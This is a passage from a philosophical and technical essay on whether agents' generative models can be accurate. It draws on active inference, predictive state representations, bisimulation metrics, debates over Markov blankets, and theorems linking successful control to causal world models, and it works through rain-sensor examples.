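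| Coin, for an agent that stays put | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constant weather, for alternating weather | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rain agent with misjudged sensor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain agent with wrong prior | No | Yes | No | No |

This view and the structural one give opposite results for the rain agents. The agent with the wrong prior is closer to the truth by Kiefer and Hohwy's objective measure, but only the agent with the misjudged sensor passes the test of sequences.

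A defender of the behavioural view can reply that if rain ever makes a difference to the agent, the difference will show up in its observations. Suppose the agent gets a second sensor of the same kind, with independent errors. Both sensors read wet on 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 17% of days, but the agent expects this on only 0.5 × 0.42² + 0.5 × 0.1² ≈ 9%, so its model no longer passes. This is a good reply, but it makes accuracy depend on which senses the agent has. The same model of the weather would be accurate for an agent with one sensor and inaccurate for an agent with two. Some causal differences may also go undetected by all of the agent's senses.

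Rosas and colleagues accept this dependence. They want to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and they argue that a simulation needs to capture only the agent's possible actions, the possible outcomes and the statistical relation between the two. Their title refers to the philosophical thought experiment of a brain in a vat, in which a computer sends simulated signals to a brain that may be unable to tell they are simulated. If the simulation is good enough, the brain's model of an ordinary world outside would pass the test of sequences.

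### Models made of predictions

If only the predictions matter, a model may not need hidden causes. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman and Sutton (2001) proposed describing a system's state by predictions of what an agent would observe if it took various actions. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) developed the theory from a table with infinitely many rows and columns. Each row is a history of actions and observations, and each column is a test, meaning a series of actions and the observations that would count as success. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. Singh and colleagues regard this table as the system itself and require a model to reproduce it exactly, which is another form of the test of sequences.

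The agent that stays in one town shows how such a model works. Let f be its forecast that the next reading will be wet, starting at 0.5. The probability that the next two readings are both wet turns out to be f − 0.09. Dividing by f gives the new forecast after a wet reading:

f⁺ = 1 − 0.09 / f.

After a dry reading, the rule is f⁺ = 0.09 / (1 − f). One wet reading raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.89. If the second reading is dry instead, the forecast returns to 0.5. An agent that reasoned about the two towns by Bayes' rule would make the same forecasts, but neither rule here includes a term for the town. The forecast still contains the information about the town, because anyone who knew about the two towns could calculate the probability of being in the wetter one as (f − 0.1) / 0.8.

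In this example, the probability of any test is a weighted sum of two predictions, f for a wet reading and 1 − f for a dry one. Singh and colleagues call a set of tests whose predictions can be combined in this way the core tests. A system that a POMDP with k states can describe never needs more than k of them. The weights can be negative, as in f − 0.09 = 0.91f − 0.09(1 − f). The probabilities in a POMDP cannot be negative, so predictive models are more general. Singh and colleagues cite a system found by Herbert Jaeger that needs only three core tests but that no model with a finite number of hidden states can reproduce. An agent whose generative model was a finite POMDP could not exactly match a world that contained such a system.

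Among models whose states carry no more information about the future than the past does, the smallest is the one that merges all histories with the same predictions. Merging equivalent hidden states, by contrast, does not always produce the smallest model, as Rosas and colleagues note. The two towns, for example, have different odds and so cannot be merged, even when the agent moves every night. But every history then leads to the same forecast, so merging histories leaves only one state, equivalent to a coin.

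*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains these models with the idea that anyone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about a system's state. The rain agent with the misjudged sensor knows the odds for all possible tests but is still wrong about the rain. The idea therefore holds only if a system's "state" means whatever bears on future observations, which is where the structural and behavioural views disagree.

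### Which actions count

The test of sequences covers every series of actions, including those the agent would never choose. Suppose the agent in the two towns can decide each night whether to stay or to have somebody toss the coin again. If it stays, each new reading shifts the odds, and there is no limit to the number of different forecasts it may need. But if it never stays for more than two nights before asking for another toss, it needs only five forecasts for a wet reading: 0.11, 0.18, 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89. If it asks for a toss every night, the coin model is enough.

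Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same form in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An exact model of their environment needs infinitely many states to cover all possible actions, but only finitely many to cover those a particular simple controller takes. They define the full model's states by grouping histories that give the same predictions for all future observations under all future actions. Because this definition takes account of past observations, the coin model would not meet it for an agent that stays put.

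The behavioural view comes much closer to the idea of models built for action if the test covers only the actions an agent actually takes. Without this restriction the two differ, although Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai offer their definition as a formal account of such models. For example, a simulated bacterium with harmless errors about tumbling fails both the comparison of distributions and the comparison of sequences, because both cover all actions.

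The restriction also brings back the main objection to such models, that they fail when circumstances change. An agent that has always changed towns at night can predict perfectly with the coin model, but its forecasts will go wrong the first time it decides to stay.

### From equivalent to close

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai list several limits of their proposal. It covers only discrete probabilities, whereas much of active inference uses continuous quantities, for which bisimulation is harder to define. Smithe (2022), in *Open dynamical systems as coalgebras for polynomial functors*, had already used coalgebras to describe active inference in continuous time, but as a general account of such systems, without comparing model and world. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai also leave out learning and the choice of actions. Their definition describes an agent whose model already matches the world,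 and does not explain how the match came about. They suggest that existing algorithms might help, because comparing two systems amounts to finding equivalent states within one larger system that contains both, and machine learning researchers already have methods for that.

The most serious limit is that the equivalence is exact. No brain will get every probability exactly right, so no brain has a model equivalent to the world in this sense. Work on merging states faces the same problem. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a small change in the transition probabilities can make two equivalent states no longer equivalent. If a downpour turned dry with probability 0.31 and a drizzle with probability 0.3, they would count as different states, just as rain and sunshine do.

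A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup required that only equivalent states have a distance of zero, and that small changes to the probabilities leave equivalent states close together. Their metrics add up two things, the difference in immediate rewards and the difference in what is likely to happen next. For an agent that has a sensor and no rewards, the probability of a wet reading can take the place of the reward:

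d(s, t) = |p(wet | s) − p(wet | t)| + c W(s, t).

Here W measures how far the probabilities for the next state after s are from those after t. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance d between the two states. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If the agent has several actions, the distance is the largest that any of them gives. Although d is defined using W, which itself depends on d, the equations have a single solution.

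For example, suppose that c = 0.5 and that the two rainy states turn dry with probabilities 0.3 and 0.31. Suppose also that a dry day turns rainy with probability 0.2, that the sensor reads wet on 10% of dry days, and that any rain the next day is equally likely to be drizzle or downpour. The distance between drizzle and downpour is then about 0.005, and the distance from either to the dry state is about 1.06. Merging the two rainy states is no longer exact, but it is a much smaller mistake than merging rain with dry weather.

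According to *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022), when the distance formula includes rewards, merging states that lie close together only slightly changes the best total reward an agent can expect, provided that the metric gives the future as much weight as the agent does. This would make precise the idea that a model should be "close enough" for the agent to achieve what it prefers. It requires putting back the rewards that predictive processing leaves out, or treating preferences over observations as rewards. Calculating the distances exactly also takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the work for one standard method grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the work by at least 32.

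The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of equivalence. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) defines approximate bisimulation between distributions over states, the level at which Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai make their comparison. But a metric that gave a distance of zero whenever Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai's definition held would put the coin model at zero distance from the world of the agent that stays in one town. A graded version of the test of sequences avoids this. The simplest is the KL divergence between the world's and the model's distributions over sequences of observations. For the agent that stays put, the coin model's divergence grows by about 0.37 nats with each reading. Kiefer and Hohwy considered this kind of measure at best a proxy for accuracy, but on the behavioural view it measures accuracy itself.

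In all of these comparisons, we assume that we know which POMDP is the agent's model. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai hold that brain states change in a way that an observer could interpret as the use of such a model, not that the brain literally contains one. For the agent that changes towns every night, the coin model and a model with both towns in it make exactly the same predictions, so an observer who knew only the agent's predictions could ascribe either model to it.

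## The view that the model belongs to the scientist

If two generative models fit an agent's predictions equally well, the agent may have neither. A hanging chain settles into the shape with the least potential energy. An engineer can find that shape by solving an optimisation problem, but the chain reaches it without solving one. Likewise, a neuroscientist may use a generative model to describe an animal that does not contain one. It would then make no sense to ask how accurate the animal's model is.

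Writers who hold this view make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the model is only a tool for describing organisms, that to read it literally is to mistake an idealisation for a mechanism, and that the whole organism enacts the model without encoding it in its brain. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each has different consequences for accuracy.

### A tool for describing organisms

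The philosopher Thomas van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, separates a model of an organism, which a scientist uses, from a model that the organism itself uses. He argues that writers on the free energy principle slide from one to the other, and he finds the slide in a passage by Friston that runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms keep themselves within a limited range of states.
2. In mathematical terms, they keep the average surprisal of their sensory states low.
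3. Low surprisal is the same thing as high evidence for a model.
4. Raising a lower bound on that evidence is approximate Bayesian inference.
5. Organisms therefore infer the causes of their sensations.

Van Es accepts the equivalences but points out that they hold between mathematical descriptions. Scientists can therefore describe survival as inference, but it does not follow that inference is the mechanism that keeps the organism alive.

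Van Es adds that the formalism applies too widely to show that anything has a model. Theorists have applied it to coupled pendulums, human cultures, and environments that supposedly model the organisms living in them, though it is hard to say what part of a forest could hold a model of a deer. Some theorists reply that organisms differ from pendulums because they can adjust how they interact with their surroundings. He calls this reply ad hoc unless someone explains why that ability should turn a description of a system into something the system uses.

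According to van Es, the covariation between organisms and their surroundings is real. A tree's rings covary with its age, so a botanist can use them to estimate its age, but the tree has no model of how old it is. Van Es therefore rejects Kiefer and Hohwy's use of KL divergence to measure misrepresentation. Following Kirchhoff and Robertson, he says the divergence measures only covariation, which has no content that could be false.

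This is not quite right about the divergence, because it differs between the three rain agents even though their beliefs covary equally well with the weather. Van Es can still reply that calling an internal state "90% confidence in rain" already interprets it, and that without an interpretation the agent contains no probabilities to compare with the weather.

On this view, the scientist's model is accurate to the extent that it describes the organism correctly. The best model of the rain agent with the wrong prior gives rain a prior probability of 0.5, because that value predicts the agent's behaviour. If the scientist changed it to 0.2, the model would describe the agent less accurately, even though 0.2 is closer to the real chance of rain.

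One objection is that these models predict behaviour well because organisms use them. Van Es answers that scientists also predict the weather and the size of animal populations with models, and nobody concludes that the weather uses one. But weather models succeed partly because their variables for pressure and temperature correspond to real pressures and temperatures. By the same reasoning, a successful model of an animal is some evidence that the animal has states corresponding to the model's variables, even if it never uses a model.

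### Idealisations and the literalist fallacy

In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) argues that models of the mind contain idealised terms with no counterpart in reality, like the physicist's frictionless plane. One of his examples is edge detection. Neuroscientists often describe early vision as computing the "Laplacian of a Gaussian", which means blurring an image with a bell curve and taking second derivatives to find abrupt changes in brightness. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff points out that the formula requires a bell curve that extends to infinity, exact derivatives and infinitely precise numbers. He thinks it is useful to treat neurons as if they computed this function, but misleading to say that they do.

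An electronic computer cannot meet those requirements either, as Kirchhoff accepts. It can only approximate the function, to any precision an engineer chooses, and he does not conclude that computers never compute. The idealisation therefore does not distinguish brains from computers. His case depends on the further claim that there is no evidence that nervous systems compute, and neuroscientists could dispute that claim without addressing the idealisation.

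He treats representation similarly. Researchers find that a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the world and conclude that the firing represents the feature. In an online discussion of the book, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that physicists know what friction is before they set it to zero, whereas nobody knows what neural representation is before idealising it. Kirchhoff agreed that the cases differ, and said that without the idealisation there is no representation at all. This weakens the analogy, because real gases behave more like an ideal gas as their pressure falls, whereas on Kirchhoff's view nothing in the brain comes closer to representing. He needs a separate argument that covariation never amounts to content.

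Kirchhoff still counts himself a scientific realist, meaning he thinks science can aim at true or approximately true descriptions of the world. He, Kiverstein and Robertson defend this position against van Es and others in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*. The "literalist fallacy" is to conclude that a model is only an instrument because it is not literally true of organisms. No real engine is a perfectly reversible Carnot engine, for instance, but engineers use that fiction to estimate how efficient real engines can be. Similarly, organisms may not literally minimise variational free energy, but they do avoid surprising states, and the model helps explain how.

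The two sides are closer than the accusation suggests. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree with van Es that the generative model is a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations. They call this a reason for realism, and van Es says his own view is compatible with realism about those relations. In both positions, the organism has no model that could be accurate about the world. Hohwy, whom Kirchhoff and colleagues quote in support, goes further, holding that a system literally performs approximate inference if its states approach those it would have under exact inference, even if it never calculates with probabilities.

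Kirchhoff's book also gives scientists a way to assess how well an animal is doing. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he explains that idealised parts of a model are neither true nor false of their target. Geneticists use the Hardy–Weinberg model, in which an infinite population mates at random without selection, mutation or migration, so gene frequencies never change. Making the population infinite removes chance. If real frequencies depart from the model's, geneticists can look for causes such as selection. A scientist could use Bayesian inference as the same kind of baseline. After a wet reading, an ideal observer who knew the climate would give rain a probability of 0.69, and the scientist could ask why an agent behaves as though it were 0.9. Accuracy would then be the scientist's comparison of the agent's responses with the ideal.

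### A model that the organism enacts

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, accept that organisms have generative models but deny that brains encode them. The two densities are the generative model, p, and the approximate posterior, q. An organism's internal states encode q by fixing its parameters, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. The organism's behaviour only "entails" p, in that the organism acts as if it expected to remain in the states typical of its kind. A fish behaves as though being in water were highly probable, but no part of it has to store that probability.

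On this reading, the generative model, p, is a control system that specifies what ought to be the case for a creature of that kind. A fish stranded on land should get back into the water rather than revise its expectation of water to match its surroundings. Many of the expectations in p come true only because the organism acts on them, so a mismatch with the present situation need not be a defect. *A tale of two densities* does allow that the approximate posterior, q, has something like the structural similarity that Gładziejewski and others look for, so q is what can be accurate or inaccurate about the world.

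This division becomes hard to maintain once the organism learns. Once the rain agent learns how often it rains, its belief in rain after a wet reading falls from 0.9 to 0.69. Some internal state must preserve that change between readings, when the agent has no new evidence about the weather. If that state counts as part of q, the agent encodes its prior after all, and the prior can be wrong. If it doesn't, the account leaves out the part of the agent that explains its error.

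Van Es also objects that the paper gives the generative model "causal bite", since a description cannot cause the behaviour it describes. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston reply in effect that the model shapes the slopes of free energy that guide the organism's choice of action. But slopes in a mathematical function do not physically cause behaviour. The cause is more likely to be the lasting physical states that make the organism respond as it does, and on this account those states are not the generative model.

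### The dispute over Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a device for reasoning about networks of variables. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to it. Suppose that clouds cause rain, and that both rain and a sprinkler make the grass wet. The blanket of rain then consists of the clouds, the grass and the sprinkler. The sprinkler belongs to the blanket, even though it isn't part of any physical boundary around the rain, because anyone who sees wet grass will think rain less likely on learning that the sprinkler was on.

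Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and contrast them with "Friston blankets", which theorists treat as real boundaries between organisms and their environments. As Kirchhoff and colleagues report the argument, theorists can keep the statistical device, which is useful but has so far revealed little about the nature of life or cognition. If they instead claim that the boundary is real, they need assumptions about the world that the mathematics does not supply.

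Kirchhoff and colleagues see a third option, using the statistical device to represent a real boundary indirectly. An engineer who builds a scale model of a bridge also has to interpret it as a model of the bridge, and this doesn't make the model arbitrary. *Making reification concrete* also replies to Bruineberg and colleagues. It defines reification, roughly the mistake of treating part of a model as a real thing, and concludes that the work they criticise doesn't meet the definition.

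These replies show that theorists can talk about real boundaries without confusing them with mathematics, but not that a given organism has the right kind of boundary. An engineer can measure the bridge, and the corresponding test for an organism is whether it meets the independence condition in the definition of a Markov blanket. Many simple systems fail this test.

A structural realist would commit to even less. Beni (2024), in *Structural Realism About the Free Energy Principle, the Best of Both Worlds*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Worrall. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory dropped the elastic ether but kept Fresnel's equations. Beni argues that the equations for entropy, information and free energy have a similar continuity, so a realist can believe in the structure they describe without believing in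 any particular entity behind it. Beni concedes that the free energy principle lacks detail about mechanisms. Without that detail, equations that also describe heat and gases cannot establish that brains have generative models.

The position of the blanket also determines what a model can be wrong about. Van Es notes that Hohwy places it at the edges of the nervous system, so the rest of the body counts as part of the outside world. A woman who misjudges where her arm is then has an inaccurate belief about a hidden state. Other theorists draw the blanket around the whole organism. Her arm is then on the inside, and since q covers only external states, her mistake is not about anything q describes. If the choice between these blankets depends only on the scientist's interests, then whether the woman's model was wrong depends on them too.

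### Maps of maps, and "as if"

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny that they mistake their map for the territory. In their account, which they revised in 2025, the scientist's map is a joint distribution over the external, blanket and internal states of a whole system. The system's internal states encode q, a distribution over external states alone. The scientist is therefore mapping a part of the territory that itself behaves as if it were a map, and the two maps are different mathematical objects.

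This answers the accusation of confusion, but not van Es's complaint about pendulums and forests. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston hold that a thing represents a quantity if a scientist can model it as estimating that quantity, and they accept that most things behave like maps at some level of description. By that standard, a tree's rings could represent its age. Van Es would say that they have only relabelled covariation as representation.

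They also argue that the free energy principle provides the best possible model of such systems, given what the modeller knows. The argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the most spread-out distribution consistent with her information. They show that minimising free energy is equivalent to applying this principle under a suitable constraint. But such a model can still be inaccurate. For a person who knows nothing about the local climate, maximum entropy gives rain a probability of 0.5, which is the rain agent's wrong prior. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston acknowledge that someone can hold an optimal map of the wrong territory.

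In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on Kirchhoff's book, Friston explains why his papers so often use the phrase "as if". He means a mathematical equivalence, not a loose comparison. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and Friston says this description involves no approximation at that scale. Someone who wants to land there needs a finer scale that includes the craters. Friston thinks neural activity, at the scale of whole populations of cells, can be exactly described as inference under a generative model.

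An exact equivalence would answer Kirchhoff's charge that the description distorts the brain, but not van Es's objection, because an equivalence works in both directions. A theorist who can redescribe neural activity as inference can also redescribe the inference as neural activity and leave out beliefs. Friston himself says the equivalence allows several interpretations.

He also has another argument against the view that models belong only to scientists. Scientists are organisms too, and in his view every scientific model is part of somebody's own generative model. Van Es can reply that scientific models depend on training and on a community that uses them, and that organisms were coping with their surroundings long before such communities existed. They would then disagree about whether a scientist needs a private model in her brain to use a public one.

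### What explains perceptual error

Suppose someone walking at dusk mistakes a coiled rope for a snake and jumps back. If her brain has a generative model, the model assigned too high a probability to a snake. Otherwise, something else must explain her mistake.

*A tale of two densities* can locate the error in q, which the organism does encode. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* likewise treats hallucinations and delusions as false inferences, in which a person's map contains something that the territory lacks. Van Es cannot say this, because he denies that internal states have content. He says that the organism has fallen out of alignment with its surroundings, and calls this "negative covariance". (The term is unfortunate. In statistics it means that one quantity rises as another falls, and two quantities related in this way can carry a great deal of information about each other.)

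It is harder to say what the walker's internal state should be aligned with. At dusk it occurs around both snakes and coiled ropes, so it covaries better with "snake or rope" than with "snake". If it should be aligned with "snake or rope", the walker who reacts to a rope has made no mistake. Van Es could appeal to biological function, as Pain and Mann do. If evolution favoured the state because it made people jump away from snakes, a rope is the wrong thing to trigger it. This does not require a generative model in the brain, but a state with the function of responding to snakes is already very like a state that represents them, so van Es would be conceding much of what he denied.

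Errors also come in patterns. The rain agent with the wrong prior overestimates the chance of rain after both kinds of reading, and that prior accounts for both errors. Van Es could say that the prior is just a compact summary of the agent's responses. Whether it is more than that depends on how the agent works inside, which an experiment could help reveal.

Suppose two agents both respond to a wet reading with 0.9 and to a dry one with 0.1. One stores a separate response for each reading, while the other calculates its responses from a prior and the reliability of its sensor. An experimenter then tells them whether it rained, but only after wet readings, and it rained 69% of those times. The first agent lowers its response to wet readings to 0.69 and leaves its response to dry readings at 0.1. The second, if it still trusts its sensor, infers that the prior probability of rain is 0.2, so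 it also lowers its response to dry readings to 0.03, despite having had no feedback on them. If animals generalise in this way, they probably have some internal state that functions as a prior.

### Following a model without containing it

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai take a middle position, that an observer can interpret changes in the brain as updates to a model the brain does not contain. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* mentions a general account of the same kind, in which a physical process implements a computation if a suitable "interpretation map" connects the two.

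Let m be an internal state, let f(m, o) be the state that follows it after the reading o, and let I(m) be the belief that the observer assigns to m. The interpretation is consistent if, for every m and o,

I(f(m, o)) = the Bayesian update of I(m) after o.

The observer reaches the same belief whether they let the system change and then interpret it, or interpret it first and then apply Bayes' rule.

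Take the agent that stays for good in one of two towns, where its sensor reads wet on either 90% or 10% of days. Suppose its only internal state is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one after a wet reading and goes down by one after a dry reading. By Bayes' rule, a wet reading multiplies the odds that the agent is in the wetter town by 9, and a dry reading divides them by 9. An observer can therefore interpret a count of m as the belief that the agent is in the wetter town with probability

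9ᵐ / (1 + 9ᵐ).

Counts of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988, and the interpretation is consistent after any series of readings. The counter has no part for either town and never calculates a probability, but it follows the updates of a model that includes both. Consistency also requires more than covariation. A counter that stopped at 1 would still covary with the town, but this interpretation would fail because a second wet reading should raise the belief and the count would not change.

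The agent can be right or wrong only under an interpretation, and there is more than one. In a model where the sensor reads wet on 80% of days in one town and 20% in the other, each reading changes the odds by a factor of 4. The agent's counter fits this model as consistently as it fits the original, with a count of 1 meaning a probability of 0.8. If the true rates are 90% and 10%, the agent is accurate under the original interpretation and too cautious under this one. An observer who always chose whichever interpretation made the agent accurate would never find an error.

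The agent's actions help narrow the choice. Suppose that it builds a shelter as soon as it is at least 95% confident of being in the wetter town. If it follows the model with rates of 90% and 10%, it will build at a count of 2. If it follows the model with 80% and 20%, a count of 2 gives it only 94% confidence, so it will wait for 3. An agent that waits for 3 therefore seems to underestimate its sensor. But an agent that followed the accurate model and wanted 99% confidence would also wait for 3. To judge whether the agent's model is accurate, an observer also has to know how much confidence the agent requires before it acts.

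## Whether good predictions require a correct model

Suppose an agent can observe both the weather and its sensor. It rains on half of all days, the sensor reads wet on half of all days, and the two agree 90% of the time. In one model, rain causes wet readings. It rains with probability 0.5, and the sensor reads wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. In another model, wet readings cause rain. The sensor reads wet with probability 0.5, and it rains with probability 0.9 if the sensor reads wet and 0.1 if it reads dry.

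The second model is absurd, but it fits the data just as well. Both models assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to rain with a wet reading, 0.45 to no rain with a dry reading, and 0.05 to each kind of mismatch. Every series of observations therefore has the same surprisal under both. A penalty for complexity doesn't favor either model, because each has three adjustable probabilities.

In a third model that also fits, damp air is present on half of all days and causes both rain and wet readings. Rain and the readings each independently match the presence or absence of damp air on 94.7% of days, so they agree with each other on 0.947² + 0.053², or about 90%, of days.

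The agent with the misjudged sensor went wrong because it never saw the weather. Here the agent sees everything it is trying to predict, but more data of the same kind still won't help it find the correct model. Its predictive success would be unsurprising even if its model had cause and effect backwards.

### What acting can reveal

The agent can learn more by interfering. If it pours water on the sensor, the sensor reads wet whatever the weather. The chance of rain then stays at 0.5 if rain causes wet readings, but rises to 0.9 if wet readings cause rain. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it as do(wet), to distinguish making the sensor read wet from observing that it does.

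| Model | Rain, if the agent finds the sensor wet | Rain, if it makes the sensor wet | Wet reading, if it makes it rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes wet readings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wet readings cause rain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Damp air causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If rain causes wet readings, each day on which the agent pours water and then checks the weather provides an average of 0.51 nats of evidence against the reversed model. Ten such days typically give odds of about 165 to one against it, whereas a lifetime of only watching gives no evidence against it. The agent has to account for having produced the wet reading itself, because if it treated the reading as an ordinary one, it would expect rain.

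Some ambiguities remain whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent can pour water on its sensor but cannot make it rain. Pouring water will not let it learn whether rain or damp air causes the readings. It would need to interfere in some other way, such as by putting a roof over the sensor that keeps off rain but lets in damp air. If two models make the same predictions for every possible series of actions, no experiment available to the agent can distinguish them.

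Questions about what would have happened are harder still. Suppose an animal can open one of two doors each day, and each door has food behind it half the time. In one case, either both doors have food or neither does. In another, exactly one door always does. The animal finds food on half the days in either case. But when it finds nothing, the other door is empty in the first case and has food in the second. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows more generally that, unless outcomes are certain, knowing exactly what each action tends to cause is not enough to determine what a different action would have caused on the same occasion.

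So good passive prediction does not require a correct causal model. Several theorems concern harder tasks, in which an agent must control its surroundings or achieve goals in them.

### Good regulators

The best-known result on this question is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. They concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds in regulating for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

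The proof establishes only that the best simple regulator always responds in the same way to the same conditions. For example, a regulator might measure the weather and set the heating in a greenhouse. It is successful if the temperature has the lowest possible entropy, or average surprisal, which means that the temperature varies as little as possible. Suppose it sometimes uses one setting and sometimes another in the same weather. If the two settings lead to different temperatures, it could reduce the entropy by always using the better one. If they lead to the same temperature, switching between them at random adds needless complexity.

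Conant and Ashby treat this rule from weather to settings as a model of the weather. But Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the rule could be trivial. If an open vent keeps the greenhouse at the same temperature in all weather, the best regulator always leaves the vent open. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state and so doesn't need to infer it. And low entropy is an odd standard of success, because a regulator could meet it perfectly by keeping the greenhouse at a constant freezing temperature.

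*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), one attempt to rescue the idea, measures success by how much a regulator shortens the simplest possible description of the system's output. The greater the reduction, the more the result favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of information. This is a claim about which pairs are likely, and the rain agents show that an agent can share information with the world and still be wrong about it.

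Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that many artificial creatures perform tasks with apparently no model. They prove that an observer can still always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer can use the true environment as the model, but a much simpler model, even a trivial one, may also fit. The theorem therefore applies widely, but it no longer counts against the view that the model belongs to the scientist rather than the agent.

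### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. An example is the cruise controller described earlier, which held its speed on a hill by accumulating past errors. Once the speed error is zero, it carries no further information about the hill, so any controller that receives only the error must be able to keep producing the necessary constant force by itself.

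On a road that rises and falls in regular waves, the controller has to keep producing a force that rises and falls at the same rate, even when the error is zero. It therefore needs an internal part that oscillates at that frequency, in effect a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

This argument does support an inference from a controller's success to its internal structure, but only under strong assumptions. The controller must remove the error completely, and it must have no other source of information about the road. A controller that pushes harder as the car slows down can keep the error small without an internal copy of the disturbance. Even when there is a copy, it covers only how the disturbance changes over time. An oscillator of the right frequency has no part that represents hills or gravity, and it would work equally well if gusts of wind produced the same forces.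 It is closer to being synchronized with the disturbance than to being a map of what causes it.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo connect this kind of model with the interpretation maps described earlier, which assign a belief to each internal state. They show that a system with an internal model in the control theorist's sense is a special case of a system that an observer can consistently interpret as updating beliefs. These beliefs only rule possibilities in or out, so the result does not guarantee that the agent avoids the rain agents' error, which was having the wrong probabilities.

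### Coping with changes to the world

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know if it is to keep making good decisions when the world changes. In their setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. They assume that

- the decision affects the payoff but not the rest of the environment,
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and
- the agent does well after any local intervention on any environmental variable, or any random mixture of such interventions, when told which has occurred.

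They prove that for almost all such problems, a perfect agent's decisions are enough to work out the whole causal model of the variables that influence its payoff, including those it cannot observe. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and has to decide without seeing the weather or the sensor. We tell it that somebody will prevent rain with probability m, and will otherwise make the sensor wet. If x is the chance of rain after somebody makes the sensor wet, the overall chance of rain is (1 − m)x, and the agent should carry the umbrella if this exceeds 0.5. If wet sensors cause rain, x is 0.9, so the agent should carry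 the umbrella until m reaches about 0.44. If rain causes wet readings, x is 0.5, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home for any m above zero. We can therefore infer the direction of causation from the agent's choices, without examining its internal workings.

An approximate causal model can still be recovered from an agent whose average payoff falls slightly short of the best possible. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the weakest causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

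The least realistic assumption is that the agent can handle a very wide range of changes. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment must understand how that treatment affects their diseases, but no doctor faces every possible intervention on every variable in the body. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have correspondingly less complete causal knowledge. That seems right, but their theorems do not cover this case. They also expected to drop the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do.

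### Achieving many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can be given many different goals in a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the environment's exact state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A failure rate of δ means that, on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

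Again, the agent's choices reveal the probabilities. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 30% of the time and then swings shut. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. Press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
2. Press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The second way has the better chance when k = 2, at 62%, and the first when k = 3, at 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches buttons at k = 3, and the formula (k − ½) / 10 gives an estimate of 0.25 for the chance that the door opens. With a hundred pushes, it switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

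Richens and colleagues prove that for every transition, with true probability P and estimate P̂,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible error is:

| Depth of goals | No failures (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
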